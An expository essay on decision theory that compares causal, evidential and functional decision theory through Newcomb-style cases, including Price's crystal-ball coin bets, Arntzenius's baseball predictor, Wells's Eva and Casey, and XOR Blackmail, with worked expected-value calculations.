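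Taylor's *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* applies a similar idea to any program that can read its own code. A program that goes left should think that if it had gone right, it would have had, and read, different code. It never has to suppose that a fixed program gives an output it doesn't give, which is what Schwarz objected to in FDT. Taylor expects the resulting theory to have a lot in common with EDT.

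Demski doubts that an agent would make good decisions by imagining that it has different code. Suppose a program has repeatedly found that going left pays 10 and going right pays 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a world in which its code is different, and the payoffs in that world may be different too. If going right pays 100 in the imagined world, the program may go right in the actual world and get 5. Coin Flip Creation avoids this problem because its rules specify what is in the box for each way of making the agent.

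## A fair coin and a reliable report of how it lands

The builder in Coin Flip Creation tossed a coin and made the agent to match. Price describes a coin that lands only after the agent has chosen, and that had no part in making her. She may bet on heads or tails, and neither bet costs her anything:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on heads | $100 | $0 |
| Bets on tails | $0 | $50 |

The coin is fair. But an informant with a crystal ball, whom the agent has good reason to trust, tells her that the coin will land tails about 99 percent of the time when she bets and about half the time when she doesn't.

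If she goes by the coin's chances, betting on heads is worth 0.5 × 100 = $50 and betting on tails is worth 0.5 × 50 = $25. If she goes by the report, heads is worth 0.01 × 100 = $1 and tails is worth 0.99 × 50 = $49.50.

The 99 percent stands for Pr(tails | she bets). The last two figures also assume that it holds for either side, which the wording of the report doesn't guarantee. If she bet on heads only once in a hundred times, the coin could land heads on exactly those occasions, and the report would still be true. Price intends the simpler reading, on which tails has probability 0.99 whichever side she picks. (A report that her own bet will win would be different, since it would point to heads if she bet on heads.)

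### Known chances and crystal balls

So far "probability" has mostly meant a degree of confidence. An *objective chance* is supposed to be a feature of the world, such as a coin's tendency to land heads. Lewis linked the two in 1980 with a rule he called the Principal Principle. Let C be a reasonable person's confidence before she has any evidence, let X be the proposition that the chance of A is x, and let E be whatever else she learns. Then:

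C(A | X and E) = x

Someone who knows that a coin is fair should be 50 percent confident that it will land heads, even if it has just landed tails five times in a row.

The rule cannot hold for every E, as Schwarz explains in *Can evidence be inadmissible?* If E includes the fact that A is false, probability theory makes the left-hand side 0, whatever the chance was. Lewis therefore restricted the rule to "admissible" evidence, which excludes news that comes from the outcome itself, such as a time traveller or a crystal ball might bring. He thought it an "obvious blunder" to remain 50 percent confident of heads after learning that a fair coin will land heads in 99 of its next 100 tosses. By the same reasoning, the player in Price's game should be 99 percent confident of tails and bet on tails.

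One could refuse to make the exception. Price imagines a "mad-dog objectivist" who bets on heads every time because the coin is fair. When the people who bet on tails get rich, he replies that the rewards went to the irrational. Lewis said much the same about rich one-boxers, and Price asks why the reply should be any better in Newcomb's problem.

Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, defend the mad dog. They think that missing out on money can make a chooser look absurd without making her irrational, and that neither side in Newcomb's problem can show more than this about the other. A causal decision theorist who wants to be consistent can therefore bet on heads and accept looking absurd. But this seems a lot to accept for consistency, and CDT doesn't require it. The player needs only a good estimate of how the coin will land, and the report gives her a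 better one than the coin's fairness does.

### The option of not betting

Price then lets the player decline to bet, in which case she gets nothing. Both bets are free, so she seems to have no reason to decline, but the option makes clear that the report gives the probability of tails only on the condition that she bets. Price argues that Lewis now has three possible policies and that each creates a problem for him.

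He could recommend heads whether or not the player may decline. In the original game, this goes against his own exception for crystal balls.

He could recommend tails in the original game and heads once she may decline. In the original game she is certain to bet, so 0.99 is her unconditional probability of tails, and CDT can use it. Once she may decline, 0.99 is her probability of tails given that she bets. Lewis insisted that CDT use unconditional probabilities for facts the agent doesn't influence, and Price thinks this leaves only the chances, which favour heads. But it would be strange if adding an option nobody wants reversed her preference between the other two. She would also choose heads if she decided everything at once but tails if she first agreed to bet and then picked a side, since agreeing would put her back in the original game.

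Or he could recommend tails in both games. Then, according to Price, he lets CDT use the probability of tails given that she bets, which is the kind of news about an act that he wanted the theory to ignore.

Lewis wrote that he had "no firm views" about cases in which agents foresee the outcomes of chance events, and that he found these cases more of a problem than Newcomb's. Price replies that if defenders of CDT set these cases aside, they avoid defeat only by "withdrawing from the field".

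There is a gap in the argument, however. The chances are not the only unconditional probabilities available once the player may decline. Let b be her probability that she will bet. Her plain probability of tails is then:

Pr(tails) = 0.99b + 0.5(1 − b) = 0.5 + 0.49b

Betting on tails beats betting on heads when Pr(tails) is above 2/3, which requires b to be above about 0.34. She should expect to bet, because under CDT a free bet with some chance of winning is better than nothing. As b approaches 1, her probability of tails approaches 0.99, so she bets on tails in both games. She uses the same probability of tails for every option, as CDT requires.

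This calculation treats the coin's result as the fact she doesn't influence. Lewis's version of CDT used the chances instead, and Price shows that the difficulty then returns in a slightly different form. But Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* gives an independent reason to use the result. Suppose a bet costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and a trusted oracle has said it will land tails. A version of CDT that uses only the chances gives the bet an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = $25 and recommends it, which is bad advice because anyone who trusts the oracle should expect to lose $50.

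Gallow avoids this by holding fixed everything that the choice doesn't influence, including how the coin lands. We ordinarily do this in hindsight. Someone who turned down a bet on heads and then saw the coin land heads will say she would have won, not that she would have had an even chance of winning. With the result held fixed at tails, the bet is worth −$50, and CDT advises against it.

Price's player can work out which side to bet on without having any control over the coin. The probability of tails is the same whichever side she picks, so she only has to predict the result, as she would if she were betting on the weather. Whether betting at all makes the coin more likely to land tails is a separate question.

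Whether betting affects the coin would matter if she had another reason to care how it lands. Suppose a friend will give her $1,000 if it lands heads, whether or not she bets. She now faces a Newcomb problem. Under EDT, declining is worth 0.5 × 1,000 = $500 and betting on tails is worth 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $59.50, so she should decline. Under CDT, she should still bet on tails, because betting gains her $50 if the coin lands tails and costs her nothing if it lands heads.

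### A box that the toss fills

Price sets up a Newcomb problem in another way. A player may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. At midnight someone will toss a fair coin. The opaque box, to be opened tomorrow, will hold $1,000,000 if the coin lands tails and nothing if it lands heads. The informant says that the coin lands tails in 99 percent of future cases where people take only the opaque box, and heads in 99 percent of those where they take both.

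These percentages are Pr(tails | one box) and Pr(heads | both boxes), so under EDT the two options have the same values as in the game show, and taking one box is better.

This time the player can't escape the conflict by predicting her own choice, because under CDT taking both boxes is better by $1,000 however likely she thinks tails is. Taking both boxes is presumably also the right choice under FDT, since the coin doesn't run a copy of anyone's reasoning.

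Price grants that a causal decision theorist has a reply here that she didn't have in the betting games. She can tell a one-boxer who finds the million that he would have had another $1,000 if he had taken both boxes. She can't say anything like this to a player who bet on tails and won, because he would have got nothing by betting on heads.

A causal decision theorist can therefore bet on tails in both games and still take both boxes. Lewis's exception for crystal balls concerns how confident to be that the coin will land tails, while his disagreement with EDT concerns whether that confidence should vary between options. One can trust the crystal ball and still use the same probability of tails for every option, so Lewis's views conflict less than Price suggests.

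### Hall's amendment and Price's account of causes

Price's further argument against the two-boxer depends on the philosopher Ned Hall's proposal to remove the exception from Lewis's rule. Hall suggested thinking of chance as an expert who is especially good at judging how strongly one fact bears on another. A person's confidence should then match the chance given all her evidence, including anything she sees in a crystal ball. If a trustworthy crystal ball shows tails, the chance of tails given that evidence is high, so reasonable belief always matches the chance given the evidence. Lewis and Hall would place the same bet, but Lewis would say that the coin is fair and she should ignore its fairness, while Hall would say that the chances are unusual.

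Price proposes to treat causation in the same way. On his account, B depends causally on A if an expert assessing the value of bringing about A would give B a different probability given A than otherwise. In the box game, the expert would give tails a probability of 0.99 given one box and 0.01 given both. The toss therefore depends causally on the choice, and CDT itself recommends taking one box. The claim that a one-boxer would have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes is also false on this account, because the coin would then probably have landed heads.

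Anyone who dislikes this use of "cause" can keep the old one if she allows exceptions to CDT, as Lewis allowed exceptions to his rule about chance. Price thinks the choice matters little, since she should take one box either way. But he rejects keeping the old meaning of "cause" while following CDT without exception.

The account must not imply that a smoker can get rid of a gene by giving up cigarettes. Price therefore asks what would happen if a random device assigned people to the two options. People assigned to abstain would have the gene as often as those assigned to smoke, so an agent should see no link between her choice and the gene. In Newcomb problems, the result of this test depends on how the predictor works. A predictor who saw the future would foresee even a random choice, and the people assigned to take one box would get rich. A predictor who relied on psychology would do no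 better than chance at predicting random choices, and Price accepts that players should then take both boxes. He therefore recommends taking one box only when the predictor is rather supernatural, and agrees with CDT about more realistic predictors.

Price argues that an agent should treat her own choice as if it were random because deliberation puts her in a special position. If someone told her that her choice was bound to match some fact she could check beforehand, she could check it and then do the opposite. So while she deliberates, she can't regard her choice as tied to anything she could find out first. She may still regard it as tied to something she couldn't find out first, such as tomorrow's toss, and on Price's account any link that remains is causal.

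### Whether this only changes the word

A causal decision theorist may object that Price has changed the meaning of "cause" without affecting her reasons for taking both boxes. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, reply with an example that the philosopher Michael Dummett published in 1954. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it doesn't contain a bill. He keeps this up for months and can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to continue, even though the sender sealed the envelope the day before. Price and Liu add a charge of twopence for each "Click!", which makes this a Newcomb problem. Dummett at first called such a link "quasi-causation" and by 1964 was willing to call it backwards causation, but his view of what it made sense to do didn't change.

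Price and Liu then ask how the causal decision theorist tells which links are causal. She might use an independent mark, such as the rule that a cause never comes later than its effect, but then she has to explain why a sensible person should care about that mark when they could be avoiding bills. Or she might say that the causal links are those it makes sense to act on, but then she can't use facts about causes to settle whether it makes sense to say "Click!".

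This demand is fair and answers the charge of mere relabelling, since the relabelling shows that the two-boxer's notion of a cause needs a defence too. But it doesn't establish that saying "Click!" is worth twopence. The natural defence is that people act to make a difference, and saying "Click!" makes no difference to what is already in the envelope. Price and Liu would answer that "makes a difference" is as disputed as "causes", which returns the argument to the conditionals that Horgan and Lewis disagreed about. Bourne and Caddick Bourne add that a two-boxer never needed the one-boxer to accept her conditionals. She can still think that he left $1,000 behind, whatever he now means by "cause".

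### How a report can create a correlation

The two-boxer's position would be stronger if she could explain how tails might be correlated with taking one box when neither affects the other. One of Gallow's cases suggests an explanation. On Christmas Eve, two gifts are under the tree, one for you and one for your sister. One holds the toy you both want, and the other holds coal. You have a decorative sticker, which doesn't affect who opens which gift. An oracle tells you that the gift you will put the sticker on contains the toy.

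Under EDT, you should put the sticker on your own gift, and even pay to do so, because your gift will then contain the toy. CDT is indifferent. Gallow defends this indifference with a case in which your sister has the sticker and you can see into both gifts. She is about to pay $90 to put the sticker on hers, but it won't change whether her gift holds the toy or coal. Gallow thinks the sticker only seems to matter because we confuse control over what to believe with control over what is in the gift.

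The oracle's news also explains the correlation. Before the oracle speaks, there are four possibilities, because either gift could hold the toy and either could get the sticker. The news rules out the two in which the sticker ends up on the coal. In the two that remain, the sticker is on the gift with the toy. Neither location affects the other, but the oracle's news is an effect of both.

This is a problem for Price's test. If you let a random device place the sticker, you would still know from the oracle that it ends up on the toy, so the link would count as causal under the test. The box game may work the same way. Choices and tosses may be unrelated, and the informant may have seen a long run of coincidences in his crystal ball. If the choices and tosses had not matched, he would have reported something else.

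An evidential decision theorist can accept all of this and still take one box. She has heard the report, and nearly all one-boxers who have heard it and for whom it is true are rich. But the explanation shows that the two-boxer can describe the case coherently without backwards causation.

### When the choice does affect the chances

Gallow claims only that foreknowledge creates no new problems for CDT. CDT becomes unstable when the agent's choice affects the event that the oracle foretells. Suppose an agent must flip one of two coins. The black coin lands heads two times in three, and if she flips it, she wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. The white coin lands tails two times in three, and she neither wins nor loses money by flipping it. The oracle says that the coin she flips will land tails.

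Under EDT, she should flip the white coin, since flipping the black one means losing $90. Under CDT, it depends on what she expects to do. If she is going to flip the black coin, the oracle's news is about that coin, and flipping it loses $90. If she is going to flip the white coin, the news tells her nothing about the black one, which would have won her $30 on average. Let p be her probability of flipping the black coin. The value of flipping it is then:

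−90p + 30(1 − p) = 30 − 120p

This is positive only if p is below 1/4, so whichever coin she becomes confident of flipping becomes the worse choice under CDT. The citizen aiming at Alfred had the same problem. Gallow considers it a real fault, but one that CDT also has in cases without an oracle, such as the one where Death predicts whether the agent will go to Aleppo or Damascus.

In a 1982 letter quoted by Bourne and Caddick Bourne, Lewis raised a case with the opposite instability. A man must go into battle tomorrow. Armour would greatly improve his chance of surviving, but it would cost him everything he has. A trustworthy source then tells him that he will survive, but not whether he will have bought the armour. Lewis wrote that he had "no idea" whether buying it was rational, and that there were excellent reasons both ways.

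Gallow supplies figures. The man survives with probability 0.9 if he has armour and 0.1 if he doesn't. His life is worth 10 to him and his savings are worth 1. Under EDT he is certain to survive whatever he does, so going without armour is worth 11 and buying it is worth 10. For CDT, let p be his probability of buying it:

Buys armour: 10p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + p

Goes without: 2p + 11(1 − p) = 11 − 9p

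The 9 is the value of buying armour for a man who in fact goes without it, since he would have a 90 percent chance of surviving as a pauper. The 2 is the value of going without armour for a man who in fact buys it, since he would keep his savings but probably die. Buying is better if p is above 1/5, so CDT endorses whichever choice he expects to make.

Gallow points out that the oracle hasn't told him he would survive without the armour, which would be a reason to save his money. If he buys the armour, it is probably the reason he survives. But men who hear this news and keep their savings also survive, and they end up with more money.

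## Bets on ball games by someone told whether she will win

Price's informant foresaw how a coin would land. Arntzenius's predictor tells a bettor something different, namely whether her own bet will win. Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, uses the case to argue that following EDT can make people poor. Mary, who follows EDT, bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. She knows that the Yankees win 90 percent of them. Before each game she must choose one of two bets:

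| | Yankees win (0.9) | Red Sox win (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Backs the Yankees | $1 | −$2 |
| Backs the Red Sox | −$1 | $2 |

Without the predictor, backing the Yankees has an expected value of 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × (−$2) = $0.70, and backing the Red Sox has an expected value of −$0.70. Her bet neither affects the game nor gives her evidence about it, so the Yankees are the better bet under both EDT and CDT.

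The same outcomes look different if we sort them by whether her bet wins:

| | Her bet wins | Her bet loses |
|---|---|---|
| Backs the Yankees | $1 | −$2 |
| Backs the Red Sox | $2 | −$1 |

A bet on the Red Sox is now better by $1 in both columns. But a bet on the Yankees wins nine times in ten and a bet on the Red Sox wins one time in ten, so dominance is misleading here, as it was for the student who saw no point in studying. A causal decision theorist can't use these columns, for the same reason she can't use "correct" and "mistaken" in Newcomb's problem.

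### What the predictor tells her

Just before each bet, a perfect predictor of Mary's choices and of the games tells her whether she will win. This puts her in one column of the second table. If she hears that she will win, backing the Yankees is worth $1 under EDT and backing the Red Sox is worth $2, because the team she backs is certain to win. If she hears that she will lose, backing the Yankees is worth −$2 and backing the Red Sox is worth −$1. She therefore backs the Red Sox every time and loses an average of 70 cents a game (0.1 × $2 + 0.9 × (−$1) = −$0.70). If she had not listened and had always backed the Yankees, she would have gained an average of 70 cents a game.

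Arntzenius's causal bettor does just that. He hears the announcement but still gives the Yankees a probability of 0.9, so he always backs them.

Mary's alleged mistake is to hold "I will win" fixed while she compares the two bets. This requires her to suppose that whichever team she backs will win, as though the result of the game depended on her bet. *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds*, a forum post about the case, objects that the announcement doesn't apply to the bet she doesn't make. Suppose the Yankees are going to win and Mary is going to back the Red Sox, so the predictor truthfully tells her that she will lose. If she had backed the Yankees instead, she would have won, and the announcement would have been false.

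This is a fair description of the games Mary loses, but it doesn't yet determine what she should do after hearing the news. Whoever loses one of these bets would have won the other, so anyone who hears that she will lose can foresee regretting whichever bet she makes.

### A causal bettor who knows himself

In a footnote, Arntzenius assumes that the causal bettor has no opinion about which bet he will make. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, shows how much depends on this. Let p be the bettor's probability that the Yankees will win. Under CDT:

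Backs the Yankees: p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

Backs the Red Sox: −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p

The Yankees are the better bet only if p is above 2/3. Now suppose he hears that he will lose. The Yankees will then win only if he backs the Red Sox, so p equals his probability of backing the Red Sox. If he is confident he will back the Yankees, p is close to 0 and he should switch. Once he is confident he will back the Red Sox, p is close to 1 and he should switch back, so he is in the same position as the citizen aiming at Alfred.

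A bettor who knows that he follows CDT therefore can't expect to back the Yankees every time. The bettor in Arntzenius's story earns his 70 cents because he doesn't draw an obvious conclusion from what he has heard.

Wells also considers a version in which the bettor can pay a small fee before the series starts to silence the predictor. Mary expects to lose 70 cents a game if she hears the announcements and to gain 70 cents if she doesn't, so silence is worth up to $1.40 a game to her under EDT. But a causal bettor who knows himself also pays the fee, and he ends up no richer than she does.

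### Ahmed and Price's reply

Ahmed and Price (2011) make two objections in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*. The first is that the example is subtly incoherent. They base this on Dummett's discussion of when a belief in backwards causation makes sense.

The story is impossible for some bettors. Suppose someone resolves to back the Yankees if she is told she will win, and the Red Sox if she is told she will lose. If the Red Sox are going to win, the predictor can't truthfully tell her either. On hearing "You will win", she would back the Yankees and lose, and on hearing "You will lose", she would back the Red Sox and win. But Mary and Arntzenius's causal bettor each make the same bet whatever they hear, so the predictor can always tell them the truth. The difficulty limits who can play, but it doesn't remove the gap between Mary's earnings and the causal bettor's.

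The second objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of acts. Wells, who rejects EDT, accepts this objection and spells it out. Before the announcement, EDT recommends the Yankees. It recommends the Red Sox only to someone who has heard the announcement, and she should compare herself with others who heard the same thing:

| | Hears "win" | Hears "lose" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
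| Always backs the Yankees | $1, in 90% of games | −$2, in 10% of games | $0.70 |
| Always backs the Red Sox | $2, in 10% of games | −$1, in 90% of games | −$0.70 |

Among people who hear that they will win, those who back the Red Sox end up with $1 more than those who back the Yankees, and the same is true among people who hear that they will lose. People who back the Yankees are richer overall only because they hear that they will win nine times as often. This pattern is called Simpson's paradox, in which one group does better in every category but worse in total.

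The reply is right about the averages, but a two-boxer argues the same way. He says that he did better than any one-boxer whose opaque box held the same amount, and that the people who ended up richer had more in theirs. The difference is that Mary has heard the announcement, whereas he can't see into the opaque box. A defender of EDT has to explain why that difference matters so much.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

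Arntzenius devised the case to answer a taunt that one-boxers direct at two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, takes a careful version of the argument from Ahmed and Price. In this version, everyone can see in advance that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem receive far more on average than two-boxers, so CDT commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse. It is rational, the argument goes, to choose the option that everyone knows does better on average.

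Wells points out that this argument can't rest on expected returns alone, because the expected return on taking one box, calculated from the probability of the million given that choice, is the quantity EDT tells people to maximise. To persuade anyone who doesn't already accept EDT, the argument has to use the earnings as independent evidence. EDT's followers are richer in Newcomb's problem, and the best explanation is supposed to be that they choose well.

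Causal decision theorists have another explanation for one-boxers' greater wealth, which is that they had better opportunities. A one-boxer who found the million was choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while a two-boxer who found an empty box was choosing between nothing and $1,000. Wells compares them with two players, blue-eyed Blue and green-eyed Green. Each month an observer puts the million in a player's box if the player has blue eyes. Blue takes one box and nearly always gets $1,000,000, while Green takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue is much richer but leaves $1,000 behind every month. As in Levinstein and Soares's eye-colour case, even EDT recommends taking both boxes. Wells thinks that opportunity explains one-boxers' wealth in Newcomb's problem too, for example if the predictor scans players' brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have.

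Gallow (2019), in *Riches and Rationality*, presents the dispute as a conversation between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. Their transparent box holds $10,000, and the predictor correctly predicts 90 percent of one-boxers and 90 percent of two-boxers. Erica compares the two groups' average winnings, which are $900,000 for one-boxers and $110,000 for two-boxers. Chloe instead compares the two choices within the games that she, as a two-boxer, can expect to face. The million is there in one game in ten, so taking one box would average $100,000, which is $10,000 less than taking both.

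Erica thinks a comparison is fair if the players have the same options, beliefs and values. Chloe thinks they must also have the same amount of money in front of them. *Why ain'cha rich?*, an essay on Ahmed's book, agrees with Chloe but concedes that neither side can justify its comparison without assuming its own theory. Ahmed defends EDT in the baseball case by arguing that a result counts as foreseeable only relative to what the bettor knows when she chooses. The essay replies that judging theories by their expected payoff on that evidence, using probabilities given the act, already assumes EDT.

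The baseball case supports this conclusion. Mary's losses count against EDT only if we group together people who heard different announcements. Similarly, the two-boxers' small winnings count against CDT only if we group together people who faced different boxes. A one-boxer may accept the second grouping and reject the first, but then her argument rests on a view about which facts a chooser should hold fixed, rather than on the earnings.

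In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) suggests grouping people by the decision theory they follow instead of by what they know or face. This helps one-boxers in Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't vindicate EDT. When both boxes are transparent, followers of EDT end up as poor as followers of CDT, and the people who get rich are those who, like FDT agents, would leave the thousand even when they can see the million. Arntzenius calls such people insane and thinks their wealth proves nothing, while Greene takes it as a reason to look for a theory that does well in both versions of the problem.

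### Eva and Casey

Wells tries to find a case in which EDT's followers end up poorer although everyone has the same opportunities. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts a $6,000 cheque in a box if it lands heads, or a $4,000 invoice if it lands tails. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying looks absurd, since she gets the same box either way. But a predictor has also forecast whether she will pay, and has set a light accordingly:

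| | Forecast that she takes it for free | Forecast that she pays |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque | On | On or off, by a coin toss |
| Invoice | On or off, by a coin toss | Off |

The player may look at the light before she decides about the box, or she may pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

Eva follows EDT and thinks the predictor is perfect. If she sees that the light is on, paying for the box would mean that the predictor forecast it, so the box would hold the cheque and she would gain $3,000. Taking the box for free would leave a one in three chance of the invoice, for a value of 2/3 × 6,000 − 1/3 × 4,000, or about $2,667, so she pays. If the light is off, taking the box for free would make the invoice certain and cost her $4,000. Paying would leave a one in three chance of the cheque, for a value of 1/3 × 3,000 − 2/3 × 7,000, or about −$3,667, so she pays in this case too.

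Before she looks, however, her choice is not evidence about what is in the box. She can see that looking will lead her to pay for the box and lose $2,000 on average, so she prefers to pay the $2,000 fee and take the box for free, which loses $1,000 on average. Casey, who follows CDT, looks at the light and takes the box for free whatever it shows, because paying is $3,000 worse regardless of what is in the box. He gains $1,000 on average.

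The coin gives both Eva and Casey the cheque half the time, so Eva's losses aren't due to worse boxes. She knows the rules and accepts an expected loss that she could have avoided, which makes this a case of exploitation. Casey's choice is also stable, unlike the causal bettor's at the ball game, because taking the box for free is better however likely the cheque is.

If either Mary or Eva is misled, then both are, Mary by the announcement and Eva by the light, and in the same way. Mary's bet isn't correlated with the game until she hears whether she will win, and Eva's choice isn't correlated with the cheque until she sees the light. In each case the news creates the correlation, just as the oracle's news created one between the sticker and the toy.

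Eva would do as well as Casey if she could commit herself in advance to looking and then taking the box for free. Wells replies that Casey can't commit himself either, yet still does better than Eva.

Ahmed's *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* rejects Wells's argument. Ahmed finds four possible decision problems in the example and argues that EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's in each, though EDT's followers usually have better opportunities. According to Weatherson, Ahmed objects that Eva and Casey have different evidence at the first stage, because Eva expects to follow EDT later and Casey expects to follow CDT. Weatherson answers that players in Newcomb's problem differ in the same way, since a committed two-boxer expects an empty box and a committed one-boxer expects a full one. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the original argument for one-boxing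 is unfair too. This reply seems decisive against anyone who uses earnings to defend EDT, although someone could still defend Eva's choices on other grounds.

### A prize that neither theory considers

Weatherson gives a further case in which the players' expectations about themselves don't differ in this way. A player sees how a fair coin lands and then says "up" or "down". A demon hasn't seen the coin, but it has predicted her plan for each result. It hears what she says and guesses how the coin landed. She receives:

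| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, says "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, says "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, says "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, says "down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone should say "up". After tails, a follower of EDT reasons that if she says "up", the demon will have predicted that she says "up" after either result. It will then learn nothing from her word, so it will guess at random and she will average 34. If she says "down", the demon will have predicted that too, so it will correctly guess tails and she will get 44. She therefore says "down", but this plan also lets the demon recognise heads, when she gets only 40, so she averages 42 over the whole game.

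Causal decision theorists disagree about what she should do after tails. On Gallow's version of CDT, she should say "up", because that answer is better by 12 if the demon predicted "up" and worse by only 4 if it predicted "down". The demon then always guesses at random, and she averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

Followers of Gallow's theory earn more here only because the prize is as large as 400. If it were below 60, EDT's followers would earn more. The player can win this prize only after heads, when both theories recommend "up". The theories disagree after tails, when neither takes the prize into account. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT can't coherently appeal to long-run earnings, but he leaves open whether defenders of theories such as FDT can. An FDT agent does take the 400 into account after tails, because its plan for tails affects what the demon guesses after heads.

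## A demand for money from an honest predictor

Nobody profited from telling Mary whether her bets would win. In XOR Blackmail, a case from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a predictor gives a householder news of a similar kind in order to get money from her. She has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. The predictor, whom everyone knows to be honest, has found out whether the rumour is true and has forecast what she would do if he wrote to her. He sends a letter if, and only if, exactly one of these statements is true:

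- Her house has termites.
- She will pay him $1,000 when she gets the letter.

The letter explains this rule but doesn't say which statement is true. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", a logician's term for "exactly one of the two". "Blackmail" fits less well, because the predictor threatens nothing and had no part in any infestation.) Should she pay once she has received the letter?

### What each theory recommends

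Suppose for now that the predictor is never wrong. If she pays, the second statement is true, so the first must be false, and she loses only $1,000. If she refuses, the second statement is false, so she has termites and loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying, and would do so even if he asked for $900,000.

Under CDT she uses the same probability of termites, p, for both options:

Pays: −1,000,000p − 1,000

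Refuses: −1,000,000p

Refusing is better by $1,000 whatever p is, because paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. A causal decision theorist who knows that she will refuse can infer from the letter that her house is infested, so she keeps her money and calls an exterminator.

FDT also recommends refusing. The output of her decision procedure affects the forecast, and therefore whether the predictor writes to her, but not whether she has termites. Levinstein and Soares value a procedure that pays at −1,001,000 × Pr(termites) − 1,000 × Pr(no termites), and one that refuses at −1,000,000 × Pr(termites). The first sum slightly overstates the cost of paying, because a payer who has termites never gets the letter and so keeps her $1,000. Correcting this doesn't change the recommendation.

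The original version of the case, in Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), involves much larger sums. An artificial agent that trades shares sees a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code sends it a message under the same rule, asking for $100 million. An agent that would pay loses an average of 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million, while one that would refuse loses an average of 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million.

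### Ten thousand householders

Suppose that 1 percent of houses have termites, and that the predictor applies his rule to 10,000 householders who would pay and to another 10,000 who would refuse:

| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with termites | 100 | 100 |
| Letters to houses with termites | 0 | 100 |
| Letters to sound houses | 9,900 | 0 |
| Money sent to the predictor | $9,900,000 | $0 |
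| Termite damage | $100,000,000 | $100,000,000 |
| Average loss | $10,990 | $10,000 |

A policy of paying changes which households get letters but not how many have termites, and it costs an average of $990 per household.

The payers also get no better information for their money. Payers and refusers who know about the scheme can both tell whether they have termites, since a payer has them if no letter comes and a refuser has them if one does. Payers with sound houses learn this from the letter and send $1,000, while refusers with sound houses learn it for free when no letter comes.

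In a variant of this case, the predictor releases the termites himself. He writes to everyone and infests the houses of those he predicts won't pay. Leaving aside any termites already there, 10,000 people would lose a total of $10 million if they all paid and $10 billion if they all refused. This variant is much closer to Newcomb's problem, because a policy of paying changes how many houses have termites. EDT recommends paying in both cases. FDT recommends paying only in the variant, and only if refusing wouldn't discourage the predictor from trying the scheme at all. CDT recommends refusing in both cases once the predictor has acted.

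### A predictor who makes mistakes

The case doesn't need a perfect predictor. Suppose that his forecast is right 99 percent of the time, whichever way she would respond and whether or not she has termites. (His letter must then describe what he forecast, since he can't be sure what she will do.) With termites in 1 percent of houses:

Pr(termites | letter and pays) = 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9801) = about 0.0001

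Pr(termites | letter and refuses) = 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.0099) = 0.5

The second figure is no higher because sound houses are 99 times as common as infested ones, so the predictor's rare mistakes about refusers with sound houses produce as many letters as his correct forecasts about refusers with termites. EDT still recommends paying, because the expected value of paying is about −$1,100, compared with −$500,000 for refusing.

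The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers developed FDT, published *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* in 2017. In it, Soares answers questions from an anonymous critic and suggests that the problem probably still arises at 51 percent accuracy if termites cost enough compared with the payment. With the figures used here, termites cost slightly too little. At 51 percent, paying lowers the probability of termites by about 0.0008, which is worth about $790 to the agent, less than the $1,000 the predictor asks for. EDT recommends paying once the accuracy is above about 51.3 percent.

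Soares and Fallenstein present their version as one where Eells's tickle defence fails. It does fail if the forecast matches whatever the agent finally does. But suppose the predictor works only from her beliefs and desires, and she knows these as well as he does. She can then work out what he must have forecast, and infer from the letter whether she has termites. If he forecast that she would refuse, she has termites, and paying at the last moment would only show that his forecast was wrong. Her choice gives her no further evidence about termites, so EDT recommends refusing too. The tickle defence therefore works about as well here as in Newcomb's problem.

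### Before and after the letter arrives

An evidentialist who has received a letter can reply that the table of 10,000 householders includes people who did not. Among those who did, everyone who paid lost $1,000 and everyone who refused lost $1,000,000. Ahmed and Price defended Mary in the same way, by comparing her only with bettors who had heard the same announcement.

To Soares's critic, never paying seemed the best strategy at the start, but paying seemed best once the letter had come. Soares replies by listing four possible situations. An agent who would pay either gets a letter and has a sound house, or gets no letter and has termites. An agent who would refuse either gets a letter and has termites, or gets no letter and has a sound house. The agent's decision determines which pair of situations is possible, but has no influence over which one in that pair is actual. EDT compares the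 two situations that include a letter, as if the agent could move from one to the other.

He also advises her not to treat the letter as settling which situations are still possible. To make his forecast, the predictor has to work out what she would do if she received the letter and her house were sound. If she would refuse to pay, the predictor can't honestly send the letter to a sound house, so that situation never arises. She should therefore also weigh the cases with no letter, even while she holds one.

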